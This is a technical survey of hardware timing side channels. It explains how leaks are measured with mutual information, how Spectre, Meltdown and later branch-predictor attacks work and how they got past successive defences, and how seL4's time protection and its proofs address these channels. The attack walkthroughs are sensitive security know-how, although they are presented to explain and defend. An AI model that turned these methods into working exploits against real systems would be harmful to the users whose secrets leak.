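The lemma assumes that the trigger and the opportunity act on the same hidden state. If they belong to different programs, the system can separate them by giving each program its own part of a cache or by resetting the hidden state whenever the processor switches programs.

In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Heiser, Klein and Murray explain why time protection, which stops one program from affecting another's timing, could be proved without a detailed model of the hardware. They treat an instruction's execution time as a deterministic but unspecified function of the microarchitectural state. If one program can't change any of the hidden state that another program's timing depends on, it can't change that timing, whatever the function is.

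A processor can clear its hidden state whenever it switches programs and still use that state to speed up each program between switches. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, reset the caches, branch predictors and other hidden state of a high-performance processor core at every switch. With switches every 10 million cycles, programs ran only 1.0 percent slower on average.

This weakens Mcilroy and colleagues' suggestion that constant-time implementations may be the only way to avoid timing leaks. A processor can run at varying speeds as long as the variation depends only on the program that observes it. But Mcilroy and colleagues were trying to protect secrets from untrusted code in the same browser process. Heiser and colleagues separate security domains, which are groups of programs that the system's policy treats as a unit, and they don't restrict the flow of information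 inside a domain. They also exclude the shared connections between processor cores and memory, where one program can slow another down by using bandwidth at the same time.

### Measuring a leak

To judge whether a defence has worked, researchers need to know how much information a channel carries. The usual measure is mutual information, the average number of bits that an observation T reveals about a secret S:

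I(S; T) = H(S) − H(S | T)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret before the observation, in bits, and H(S | T) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose the secret is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a receiver who times a memory read gets it wrong 10 percent of the time. The uncertainty beforehand is 1 bit. Afterwards it is:

H(S | T) = −0.1 × log2(0.1) − 0.9 × log2(0.9) ≈ 0.469

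The mutual information is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits per reading. It would be zero if the receiver were wrong half the time, and only about 0.007 bits if the receiver were wrong 45 percent of the time. Even then, at 1,000 readings per second, the channel could carry a 256-bit encryption key in around 35 seconds, given an efficient error-correcting code.

Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each input. If the sender in the first example chose 1 nine times out of ten, the mutual information would fall to about 0.21 bits. The channel's capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies can achieve. In this example the capacity is 0.53 bits, which the sender reaches by using 0 and 1 equally often.

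Researchers estimate mutual information from a limited number of measurements, so chance patterns can look like a leak. For example, four runs with secrets 0, 0, 1 and 1 might take 10, 11, 12 and 13 cycles. Each time occurs only once, so within this dataset it identifies the secret perfectly. A naive calculation gives a full bit of mutual information even if running time doesn't depend on the secret.

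In *Time Protection*, Ge and colleagues deal with this by randomly reassigning the measured times to the secrets, which keeps the same times but destroys any relation between times and secrets, and then recalculating the mutual information. From 100 of these shuffles, they calculate M0, the upper limit expected from a channel with no leak, at 95 percent confidence. If the estimate from the original data, M, is greater than M0, they conclude that there is a leak. In the four-run example, every shuffle also gives one bit, so M equals M0 and the test finds no evidence of a leak.

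Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, used a similar test, with randomly paired data, on a simple RISC-V processor. The receiver filled the data cache with its own data. The sender then replaced a secret number of cache blocks, and the receiver timed how long it took to read everything again. They repeated this a million times for each defence. Their results for one version of the cache, in millibits per use, include:

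| Defence | M | M0 | Evidence of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,629 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Clearing the main caches and predictors | 10.7 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Resetting all hidden state in the core | 21.9 | 27.8 | No |

Without a defence, the channel carried about 1.6 bits per use, enough to leak a 256-bit key in under 320 milliseconds if the two programs alternated every millisecond. Clearing the main components removed over 99 percent of the leak, but smaller pieces of hidden state, such as the generator that picks which cache block to replace, still carried information.

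The full reset has a higher M than the partial one, but only the partial one shows evidence of a leak. Chance alone could explain up to 21.9 millibits in the full-reset data, but only 1.6 in the partial-reset data. Random variation as large as that in the full-reset data could also hide a real leak of a few millibits. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, sampled data can never prove that there is no leak.

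The result also depends on the attack. The table covers one way of encoding a secret in the data cache and one way of timing it. After the partial reset, Wistoff and colleagues observed the remaining leaks only as a side effect of attacking the whole cache. They expected an attack aimed directly at the smaller components to extract much more.

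## How Spectre and Meltdown leak data from processors that follow their specification

In January 2018, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors. An ordinary cache attack reveals only secrets that the victim program uses, but Spectre and Meltdown make a processor use data that the program, executed as written, would never have touched. Both rely on transient execution, work that a processor starts early and later discards.

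### How processors run ahead

Modern processors use out-of-order execution to avoid sitting idle during slow reads from main memory. They start each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready and a suitable part of the chip is free, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. They keep the results in temporary storage, then commit them to the registers and memory in the program's original order, a step called retirement.

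Running ahead is harder at a branch, where the next instruction depends on a condition. If the condition hasn't been resolved yet, the processor uses a branch predictor, which records how earlier branches went, to choose the likelier path and starts executing it. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction was right, the processor keeps the results and the program has saved time. If it was wrong, the processor discards the results, restores the registers and takes the other path. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that one laptop processor could execute 188 simple instructions beyond an unresolved branch and still execute the instructions that leaked a secret.

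An instruction is transient if the processor executes it but never retires it. The ISA describes only what retired instructions do. In Mcilroy and colleagues' model, a rollback restores the architectural state but not the whole state of the processor. Any data that transient instructions brought into the cache stays there. This leftover data can't make a result wrong, because a cached block is only a copy. Before 2018, the usual assumption was that mispredictions had no security implications.

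### Spectre variant 1: getting past a bounds check

The victim in variant 1 is a function that takes a number x from an untrusted source. It checks that x is a valid position in an array, reads the byte at that position, and uses the byte to choose an entry in a second array. Suppose the first array occupies addresses 1,000 to 1,015, so valid positions run from 0 to 15. A secret byte with the value 83 lies elsewhere in the victim's memory, at address 5,000. An attacker who supplies x = 4,000 is trying to read the secret, which the check is meant to prevent.

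The attacker first trains the branch predictor by calling the function several times with valid positions, so that the predictor records that the check passes. The ISA requires each call to return the right result, and each one does, but it places no requirement on the predictor. Arm's *Spectre-BHB* (2022), a white paper on a later variant, states that "the architecture does not describe such mechanisms".

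The attacker then removes the array's length from the cache and calls the function with an out-of-bounds index, x = 4,000. While the processor waits for the length, it follows the prediction that the check will pass and reads 83 from address 1,000 + 4,000 = 5,000. The processor has not violated the ISA, because the ISA constrains what the registers and memory contain once instructions retire, and the 83 is still in temporary storage. It has not broken any rule about memory permissions either, because the victim is allowed to read its own secret.

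The processor then multiplies the secret, 83, by 256 and reads the second array at position 21,248, which brings that block of memory into the cache. Multiplying by 256 gives each possible byte value a separate block. The ISA doesn't define a cache, so it has no rule about bringing the block into it.

When the length arrives, the processor finds that 4,000 is not below 16 and rolls back. Under the ISA, the registers and memory must then match those of a run in which the check failed. They do, but the new block remains in the cache.

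Finally, the attacker reads the second array at positions 0, 256, 512 and so on, and times each of the 256 reads. The read at 21,248 is fast, so the secret is 83. Every read returns the correct value, as the ISA requires, but the ISA doesn't specify how long a read may take. An attacker who has no access to the second array can call the function again with a valid position and time the whole call, which tends to run faster if it reads from the block that is already in the cache.

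An attacker can read through the victim's memory by repeating this with other values of x. Kocher and colleagues' unoptimized program read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Surface Pro 3 laptop. They found the weakness in three generations of Intel processors, in AMD's Ryzen, and in several Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips. A JavaScript version running in Chrome could read private memory from the browser process. Chrome had deliberately made its clock less precise, so they built their own using a thread that kept a running count.

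The bounds check in this attack is correct, and a proof that the function never reads outside its array would be sound for every run that the ISA describes. Kocher and colleagues point out that sandboxes, memory-safe languages and even programs that carry their own safety proofs all assume that the processor executes safety checks faithfully. Speculation breaks that assumption, so an attacker can read the victim's memory, but can't change it because the processor discards transient writes.

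### Spectre variant 2: choosing where the victim jumps

Some branches, called indirect branches, can lead to many destinations. For example, when a program calls a function whose address it keeps in memory, the processor may have to wait for that address. The processor predicts where indirect branches will go using the branch target buffer, a table of recent destinations.

In variant 2, the attacker puts a false destination in this table by running a program that repeatedly jumps to a chosen address, following a pattern of jumps that resembles the victim's. When the victim reaches its indirect branch, the processor starts executing at the address the attacker chose. The attacker can't put new code there, so the address must be that of a "gadget", a short sequence of instructions already in the victim's memory that happens to read a secret and then use it as an address. This access leaves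 a trace in the cache, and the attacker recovers the secret by timing memory accesses, as in variant 1.

Training the branch predictor in one program affects another because the predictor doesn't fully identify a branch when it looks it up. In Kocher and colleagues' tests, it used only some of the address bits and ignored which program the branch belonged to. This saves hardware and can't cause a wrong result, since the processor checks every prediction. Horn, a Google researcher who found Spectre independently, says in his talk *Exploiting Branch Target Injection* that unique labels in the branch target buffer are "unnecessary for correctness".

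The attacker's jumps go where the attacker's program sends them, as the ISA requires. The victim's jump also ends at its true destination, as it must, after the processor discards the gadget's results. The predictor even recorded jumps to addresses that the attacker did not have permission to execute. Those jumps raised exceptions, as the ISA requires, but the attacker's program caught the exceptions and continued.

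To test the attack, Kocher and colleagues wrote a Windows program that hashed a secret key together with the contents of a file. The program had no features designed to help an attacker. They found a gadget in a system library that Windows programs share, and used it to read the program's memory. They don't give a leak rate for variant 2.

### Meltdown: reading what the permissions forbid

Meltdown exploits a delay between reading memory and enforcing the permissions on it, and doesn't need a misprediction. In 2018, operating systems kept the kernel's memory in every program's address space, with a permission bit that barred ordinary programs from it. On Linux and OS X, this region gave access to all the machine's physical memory. An ordinary program that tried to read the region would get an exception instead of the data.

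Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, showed that many Intel processors fetched the data anyway and raised the exception only when the instruction came to retire. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker's program reads a forbidden byte. The ISA requires an exception, and the processor will raise one, but not yet.
2. Before it does, a transient instruction uses the byte to choose which of 256 blocks to bring into the cache. The processor then raises the exception and discards the byte. The ISA's demand that the program never receive the byte in a register is met.
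3. The attacker's program, having caught the exception, times a read from each block. The ISA requires correct values, which it gets, and says nothing about the times.

Lipp and colleagues conclude that on the architectural level "no security problem arises". On the hardware level, however, any program could read the machine's entire memory. The researchers leaked data at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with an error rate of 0.02 percent, using an Intel feature that cancels a group of instructions without raising an exception. Without that feature, the rate was 123 kilobytes per second. In one test, the output included passwords saved in Firefox.

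Lipp and colleagues sent one bit at a time in their Meltdown tests, because timing 256 blocks for every byte would have taken up almost all the running time. They could not make the full attack work on AMD or Arm processors, although those chips did execute instructions past an illegal read. They thought a better-optimized version might succeed.

### Whether these are bugs

None of the three attacks exploits a bug, if a bug is a departure from the specification. Mcilroy and colleagues therefore call Spectre a design flaw. But that definition of a bug leaves out what programmers relied on the hardware to do. They expected a bounds check to protect the memory behind it and a permission bit to keep kernel data from user programs, and no specification guaranteed secrecy in either case.

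The dispute is partly about who should do the repairs. According to Lipp and colleagues, industry and researchers had known for over 20 years that hardware optimizations could endanger secure software, and had accepted the risk in exchange for speed. If a cryptographic program leaked its key through the cache, people considered the program faulty. That approach was workable while only a few routines that handle keys were at risk. Meltdown works even when the operating system has no software faults, and Lipp and colleagues place its root cause in the hardware. Kocher and colleagues likewise describe it as a vulnerability specific to Intel processors, whereas Spectre affects processors from every major manufacturer.

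There is a stronger case for calling Meltdown a bug, because the ISA already marks the data as forbidden. A manufacturer can therefore fix it by withholding that data from later instructions. Checking permissions before every read would be slow, so Lipp and colleagues proposed reserving the upper half of the address space for the kernel, which would let the processor determine from the address alone whether a read was allowed. In the meantime, operating systems adopted KAISER, a change that removes nearly all kernel memory from the address space of ordinary programs. Its designers meant it to hide the kernel's location, but it also stopped Meltdown in Lipp and colleagues' tests, because it left almost no kernel memory for the attack to read.

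Withholding the data works only if the manufacturer does it throughout the processor. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar leak in the store buffer, which holds data on its way to memory. An ordinary program could use the leak to reconstruct what the kernel had recently written.

Spectre has no equivalent repair. The victim is allowed to read the data that leaks, so there is no forbidden access to block, and the processor can't check a prediction until later. Programmers can insert an instruction after a branch to stop speculation, but doing this at every branch would make programs much slower. Keeping transient reads out of the cache would not be enough either. Kocher and colleagues noted that a transient multiplication can occupy the multiplier for a time that depends on the secret, delaying the next instruction that needs the multiplier. They concluded that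 attackers could use "virtually any observable effect" of speculation, and called the available defences stop-gaps.

### Speculative noninterference

Researchers need to define what a defence against Spectre should achieve before they can tell whether it works. Ordinary noninterference is not quite suitable, because it also counts leaks unrelated to speculation. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues proposed the first formal definition of security against speculative attacks in *SPECTECTOR* (2018). Their definition compares what a program reveals with and without speculation.

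Their observer sees the address of every memory access and the destination of every jump, but not the data. Let N(σ) be what the observer sees when the program starts in state σ and runs without speculation, and let S(σ) be what the observer sees when it runs with speculation. The program satisfies speculative noninterference if:

for all σ and σ′: if N(σ) = N(σ′), then S(σ) = S(σ′)

In other words, if the observer can't tell two starting states apart in an ordinary run, speculation must not make it possible.

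Take the function from variant 1 with x = 4,000, and two starting states in which the secret byte is 83 and 84. Without speculation, the check fails and the function reads neither array, so the observer sees the same thing in both cases. With speculation, and with B as the address of the second array, the transient reads are:

| Secret | First address | Second address |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 5,000 | B + 21,248 |
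| 84 | 5,000 | B + 21,504 |

The addresses of the second read differ, so the function violates the property. If x is valid, the function makes the same two reads with or without speculation. The second read still reveals the byte, but the property permits this because speculation adds nothing to the leak.

Speculative noninterference therefore doesn't guarantee secrecy by itself, but it does for constant-time code, whose branches and memory addresses don't depend on secrets. If two starting states σ and σ′ differ only in their secrets, such code gives N(σ) = N(σ′). Speculative noninterference then gives S(σ) = S(σ′), so the observer learns nothing about the secrets from either kind of run.

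Manufacturers don't publish the details of their predictors, so Guarnieri and colleagues assume one that mispredicts every branch. They show that a program secure with this predictor is also secure with a large class of real ones. Their tool, Spectector, searches for pairs of starting states that violate the property, or proves that none exist. They tested it on 240 small programs, produced by compiling 15 known examples of variant 1 with three compilers and various settings. It detected all the known leaks and some new ones. It also found places where a compiler had added protection that the program didn't need.

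One of the defences Spectector analysed, speculative load hardening, applies a mask to addresses. On a mispredicted path, the mask replaces every bit of the secret with a 1, so the second read goes to the same address whatever the secret is. Spectector proved that this worked for the standard example.

The definition depends on which kinds of speculation the model includes. Guarnieri and colleagues' model covers mispredicted conditional branches, as in variant 1, but not the mispredicted destinations of variant 2. It also has no memory permissions, so it can't represent Meltdown. A proof in this model therefore doesn't rule out variant 2 or Meltdown, although later work on leakage contracts covers more kinds of speculation.

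### A succession of defences against variant 2

Most defences against variant 2 either erase the predictor's contents or prevent one program's training from affecting another. Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), trace how these defences developed. Several involve the return stack, a small list that the processor uses to predict where a function will return to when it ends. The main steps were:

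| Defence | What it does | Attack that got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | Replaces indirect jumps with returns, and puts a harmless prediction on the return stack first | Retbleed showed that returns can also take predictions from the branch target buffer |
| Jmp2ret (AMD) | Sends all kernel returns through one place, and erases its prediction on entry to the kernel | Inception made the processor predict calls where none existed, which filled the return stack with false addresses |
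| Safe-RET (AMD) | Puts a harmless prediction on the return stack just before each return | Interrupt Injection |
| Enhanced IBRS (Intel) | Keeps ordinary programs' predictions out of the kernel | Branch History Injection altered the record of recent branches, which helps select a prediction |
| Clearing or isolating the branch history | Stops ordinary programs from influencing that record | Training Solo made branches inside the kernel mistrain each other |

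Each of these attacks exploited an assumption the defence had made about the hardware. The abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *RETBLEED* states that software defences are only as good as "the assumptions they make on the underlying hardware".

Some failures were ordinary bugs. Intel provides an instruction barrier that should erase all predictions for indirect branches. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, found that faulty microcode (the low-level software inside the processor) caused the barrier to leave some predictions for returns in place on two recent Intel designs. Because the barrier failed at its stated purpose, Intel could correct the fault without deciding what a processor ought to keep secret.

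Researchers were still finding new attacks in 2025. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) describes VMScape, in which a customer's virtual machine reads memory from the program that runs it on the host computer. On AMD's Zen 4 processors it leaked 32 bytes per second, including disk encryption keys. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports a much faster attack, which read kernel memory at about 3 kilobytes (24,628 bits) per second with all Spectre defences switched on. But the demonstration used eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel, which many systems now deny to ordinary users.

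### Interrupt Injection

Trujillo and Yan published their own attack, TONTOU, in August 2026. It exploits the time between a processor erasing a prediction and using the next one. All the defences in the table leave this gap, because a processor can't do both at the same instant. The name stands for "time of neutralization to time of use".

For Safe-RET on the Zen 2 processor, the gap is only two instructions long. Trujillo and Yan use an interrupt to run code in it. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor pause its current work and run a kernel routine, and any Linux program can set a timer that causes one. If the timer goes off in the gap, the routine runs after the defence has put its harmless prediction in place and before the kernel uses it. Trujillo and Yan combine this with Inception, so that the routine leaves a false address on the return stack. When the kernel resumes,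 it jumps transiently to that address.

They improved their chances by removing the two instructions from the cache, which makes the gap last longer. With a suitable request to the kernel, about 2 percent of attempts then landed in the gap with the registers set as the attack required. Their results differed by processor:

| Processor | Result |
|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | Full attack: 5.47 bytes per second at 91.97 percent accuracy |
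| AMD Zen 4 | No mispredictions |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Mispredictions in 0.037 percent of trials, no full attack |
| Intel Arrow Lake | Mispredictions in 0.22 percent of trials, no full attack |

The Zen 2 machine ran a recent version of Linux with its default defences. The attack found the file containing the administrator's hashed password in 5 of 10 attempts, and an attempt took 18 minutes on average. To get the Intel figures, Trujillo and Yan added code to the kernel and deliberately lengthened the gap. A real attacker would also have to find suitable code already in the kernel, though earlier research suggests that it exists.

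The Hacker News (2026) reported that AMD engineers responded with a Linux patch, dated 2 June, that completes the Safe-RET sequence for the interrupted program, so the program no longer executes the vulnerable return. Intel's security announcement *TONTOU* (2026) says that existing guidance covers the behaviour and that the company has seen no complete attack on its processors. Arm told Trujillo and Yan that it does not "actively protect against" this kind of leak.

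AMD's approach would be hard to apply to Intel processors. Trujillo and Yan expect that the obvious repair, clearing the branch history again after each interrupt, would help the attacker on older Intel processors, because the history would then be the same every time and the processor would select the same false prediction more reliably.

### Stale predictions and shared processes

Another attack, which appeared in September 2026, targets just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs and reuse the memory when they no longer need the code. When new code replaces old, the processor executes the new code, as its specification requires. However, VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) explains that the processor may keep predictions made for the old code. An indirect branch can then jump transiently to where the old code began, which may now be the middle of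 the new code. The attacker can use this to skip a safety check or to run a constant in the program as if it were an instruction.

VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, used the small filter programs that Linux compiles inside its kernel to leak 8 bytes per second on recent Intel processors. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that the attack worked on Ubuntu 24.04 with default settings and extracted the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes. VUSec also showed that the stale predictions survive in Firefox and estimated a leak rate of tens of bytes per second, but did not build a complete attack. In Oracle's GraalVM, which runs programs in several languages, the compiler's own activity wiped out the predictions before anyone could use them.

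Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that the underlying weakness affects processors from all three companies. The hardware manufacturers replied that they already provide a way to erase predictions and that software should use it. Linux now erases predictions on every core whenever a filter program reuses memory that held an earlier one, and Oracle has also deployed a defence.

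Cloudflare's Workers service relied on a defence called DyPrIs, which detects suspicious programs and moves them out of the shared process into their own. Schwarzl and colleagues got past it with an attack that used remote timers, and The Hacker News quotes their conclusion that DyPrIs as deployed "was insufficient". Jungco (2026), in *Remote Spectre Attack Leaks Cloudflare Worker JWT*, reports that the team stole a login token from another program in the same process. At the attack's top speed, a 200-byte token would take just over two minutes to leak.

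Operating systems still do much of the work of protecting against hardware leaks. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reported three more side-channel flaws that required customers to patch their operating systems and restart their virtual machines.

### What blocking one leak at a time achieves

These defences have made attacks harder. Attackers now have to know roughly where a secret is, find suitable code in the victim, and get past several defences at once. Copying 16 gigabytes would take nine hours at Meltdown's top speed and about 93 years at the speed of Interrupt Injection. The comparison is loose because the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. Speeds have also not fallen steadily, as the eBPF attack of 2025 shows. Even a slow leak is enough to steal a password hash or an encryption key, which may be only a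 few dozen bytes long.

The published record also makes defences look worse than they are, because researchers write papers about the defences they break, and those that hold attract less attention. KAISER keeps working against Meltdown because it removes the data from the attacker's reach, so it doesn't matter how the attacker would have extracted it.

Most defences against Spectre variant 2 block one way of influencing a prediction. Their designers can't list all the others because the ISA doesn't describe the predictor. A successful test shows that a known attack no longer works, but it doesn't establish a limit on what an attacker could learn by another method. *SpecIBT* (2026), which presents a formally verified defence, attributes the repeated failures to implementation mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, unclear attacker models and overly optimistic assumptions.

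A formal proof can remove some of these causes. Whoever writes it must state what the attacker can do and which predictions the attacker can influence, and the proof covers every attack that fits that description. The proof also needs a statement of what processors may and may not reveal, which Kocher and colleagues asked in 2018 for ISAs to include. Processors would still have to comply with that statement, so a proof that relied on Intel's prediction barrier would have been sound but would not have protected anyone whose processor had the faulty microcode.

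## What the seL4 proofs exclude, and the work to prove timing isolation

The operating-system kernel seL4 has machine-checked proofs that its code meets its specification and that it can keep one program's data secret from another. The secrecy proof doesn't cover timing. Extending it to cover timing has taken new kernel mechanisms, a new processor instruction and a new way of modelling memory accesses, and the work was still unfinished in late 2026.

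### From security properties to machine code

seL4 is a microkernel, which means it provides only a few basic services, such as running threads, controlling access to memory and passing messages. Device drivers and most other system software run as ordinary programs. A program can use a kernel service only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference to an object together with a set of access rights.

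Buckley and colleagues describe the proofs as a chain of six levels:

1. statements of the security properties, including confidentiality
2. an access-control model, which groups capabilities into broad classes of access
3. the abstract specification, which defines what each system call does
4. the executable specification, derived from a prototype in the language Haskell
5. the C code
6. the machine code that the processor runs

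The lower levels settle details that the higher ones leave open. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, gives the scheduler as an example. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run. In the executable specification, it picks the first ready thread with the highest priority, and the C code adds low-level optimizations.

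The executable specification refines the abstract one, the C code refines the executable specification, and the machine code refines the C code. The original proof that the C code refines the abstract specification took around 25 person-years. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues later proved confidentiality, and they estimate in *seL4* (2013) that working on the abstract specification instead of the C code reduced their effort by about a factor of ten.

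Researchers wrote most of these proofs by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Automatic tools prove the final step from C to machine code, so on supported processors nobody has to trust the compiler.

### What the 2013 theorem covers

Murray and colleagues consider a system divided into partitions, each holding some programs and the kernel objects they use. When the system starts, a single thread has authority over everything. It creates the partitions and any permitted channels between them, then destroys itself. The theorem applies from that point on. It is a form of noninterference: information may flow between partitions only where a policy allows it. For example, a policy might allow partition 1 to send to partition 2 but not to receive anything back.

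In their model, all programs in all partitions are malicious and work together. They are written with knowledge of the kernel's code and the system's configuration, and they can make any sequence of kernel calls. The theorem states that, if its assumptions hold, they still can't learn the contents of a partition that the policy protects from them.

The proof covered all 8,830 lines of C code then in the kernel, but only for certain configurations. In these configurations, partitions take turns on a fixed schedule, so the choice of which one runs next reveals nothing. Programs can't receive device interrupts and must check the devices themselves. Partitions also can't exchange synchronous messages, in which the sender waits for the receiver, because these let information flow back to the sender. The proof also exposed less obvious leaks, such as deleting a capability, which could have effects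 that another partition would notice. Murray and colleagues excluded such cases by restricting the configuration, and found no information-flow problem that required a change to the kernel's code.

The theorem covers storage channels and what programs can deduce from the order of events, but not how long events take. One timing leak came from the kernel's design. seL4 disables interrupts while it handles a system call, so a partition could delay the next one by making a call just before its turn ended. Murray and colleagues suggested refusing kernel services near the end of each turn, but left the choice of remedy open because it would involve a trade-off with performance.

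### A false assumption and a valid theorem

The project publishes what its proofs take for granted. The main items in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* are:

| Area | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines, in the Arm version, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into the right initial state |
| Hardware | It behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
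| Cache and address-translation management | It is correct and doesn't affect what the kernel does |
| Virtual memory | The developers found all the conditions needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs |
| Devices that access memory directly | There are none, or they don't misbehave |
| Information channels | The hardware model includes all the relevant ones |

The last assumption matters only for the confidentiality proof, and the project states that it is false: "We know this not to be the case." The assumption about cache management is reasonable in a proof of correct behaviour, but it leaves out the cache's effect on timing.

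The formal proof is about a mathematical model of a machine with registers, memory and kernel data. It shows that secrets can't leak between programs on that machine, which remains true however real processors behave. The assumption about information channels is needed only to conclude that secrets can't leak on a real computer either. Because this assumption isn't one of the proof's axioms, the proof holds even if the assumption is false. A contradiction among the axioms would make the proof worthless, because in ordinary logic every statement, including the false ones, would then be provable.

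The seL4 project therefore limits the conclusion to the channels that the model includes, which in practice are all the storage channels inside the kernel. The theorem guarantees that an attacker who can read registers, memory and the kernel's replies learns only what the policy allows, but it does not cover an attacker who can also measure time.

### How time protection works

Ge and colleagues added time protection to an experimental version of seL4. They wanted the system to enforce it whether or not programs cooperate, as it does with memory protection. Security domains take turns on a processor core, and each time-protection mechanism removes one way for a domain to affect the timing of the next.

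**Flushing.** Every core has small data and instruction caches, a buffer of recent address translations, and branch predictors. The operating system can't divide these between domains, because they are small and mostly use virtual addresses, which it doesn't control, so it resets them at every domain switch. On x86 processors, no available instruction cleared only the innermost caches. Ge and colleagues had the kernel evict their contents by reading a block of data as large as the data cache and following a chain of jumps as large as the instruction cache. They called this method brittle because it depends on undocumented rules about which block a cache replaces.

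**Colouring.** The operating system can divide the outer caches between domains by choosing where in physical memory each domain's data goes. These caches are too large to flush at every switch, and flushing would not protect domains that run on different cores at the same time.

A cache consists of sets, and part of a block's physical address determines which set can hold it. On the x86 test machine, the second-level cache has 512 sets, each with room for eight 64-byte blocks. Operating systems normally hand out memory in pages of 4 KiB, or 64 blocks, and the blocks of one page go to 64 neighbouring sets. The cache therefore has 512 / 64 = 8 groups of sets, called colours, and each page can use only one of them. For a cache of size S that can hold w blocks per set, with pages of size P, the formula is:

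number of colours = S / (w × P)

If one domain has only pages of the first four colours and another has only pages of the last four, neither can push the other's data out of the cache. The innermost data cache on the same machine holds 32 KiB, also with eight blocks per set. It has 32 / (8 × 4) = 1 colour, so colouring can't divide it between domains.

**Cloning the kernel.** Programs with coloured memory still share the kernel. When a domain makes a system call, the kernel code for that call enters the cache, where another domain can detect it. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each domain its own copy of the kernel's code, stack and almost all its global data, stored in that domain's colours. The kernel's records about each program needed no extra work, because seL4 already keeps them in memory that the program supplies. A few items, such as the heads of the scheduler's queues, remained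 shared. The kernel read all of them at every switch, aiming to leave them in the same cache state each time.

A program could set a timer to interrupt another domain during its turn. The kernel prevents this by partitioning interrupts. It blocks every interrupt that doesn't belong to the current domain, except the kernel's own timer interrupt.

**Padding.** The time a flush takes can leak information. Before a processor clears its data cache, it must write any modified blocks back to memory, so a program can lengthen the next switch by modifying many blocks. To hide the difference, the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt that ended the turn. If a switch could take from 20 to 50 microseconds, every switch would have to last at least 50. The kernel waits after flushing and reading shared data, so the wait hides variation in how long both take.

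### What the experiments found

Ge and colleagues tested these mechanisms on an Intel Haswell processor and an Arm Cortex-A9. They gave each of two domains half the colours and measured leakage as mutual information.

Their first experiment showed why the kernel needs cloning. The sender and receiver had separately coloured memory and took one-millisecond turns on the same core. To send one of four symbols, the sender made one of three system calls or did nothing. The receiver counted cache misses in the parts of the cache that the kernel used for those calls. With a shared kernel on the Intel machine, the receiver learned 0.79 bits per symbol, or 395 bits per second. With a separate kernel for each domain, the leak fell to 0.0006 bits per symbol.

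That is a reduction of more than 99.9 percent, but some leak may remain. The measured 0.6 millibits per symbol is above 0.1 millibits, the upper limit expected from chance for a channel with no leak. Ge and colleagues treat a channel that leaks less than one millibit as closed or negligible, but at 500 symbols per second, 0.6 millibits per symbol amounts to 0.3 bits per second. With ideal coding, a sender could transmit a 256-bit key at that rate in about 14 minutes. On the Arm machine, the leak fell from 20 millibits to 0.0.

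They then attacked six kinds of hidden state directly. The table gives the leaks in millibits, with the limit expected from chance in brackets:

| Hidden state | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| Innermost instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
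| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

One substantial channel, through the second-level cache, stayed open on the Intel machine. Ge and colleagues suspected the prefetcher, which fetches data that it predicts a program will need. Turning it off cut the leak from 50.5 to 6.4 millibits, still above the limit of 4.1. The small leak through the instruction cache probably came from the improvised flush.

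None of the Arm results shows evidence of a leak, but some of the tests were insensitive. The branch-target channel carried only 7.5 millibits without protection, and the detection limit with protection on was 73.5 millibits, so that test could have missed a leak as large as the unprotected one.

Later work by the same group reached a less favourable conclusion about Arm. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) summarizes Ge's doctoral thesis, which evaluated x86 and two Arm platforms. All of them lacked instructions to flush many parts of the core's hidden state. Some of these parts couldn't be switched off either, so the operating system couldn't close the channels they created.

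Time protection also stopped a realistic attack across cores. The victim repeatedly decrypted a file with GnuPG, a common encryption program, while a spy on another core watched the shared cache. The gaps between the victim's uses of one function revealed the bits of the decryption key, with long gaps for ones and short gaps for zeros. With colouring, the spy could no longer detect any activity by the victim.

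Padding mattered most on the Arm machine, where varying the length of the flush leaked 1.4 bits per switch without it. With padding, the leak was within the range expected from chance.

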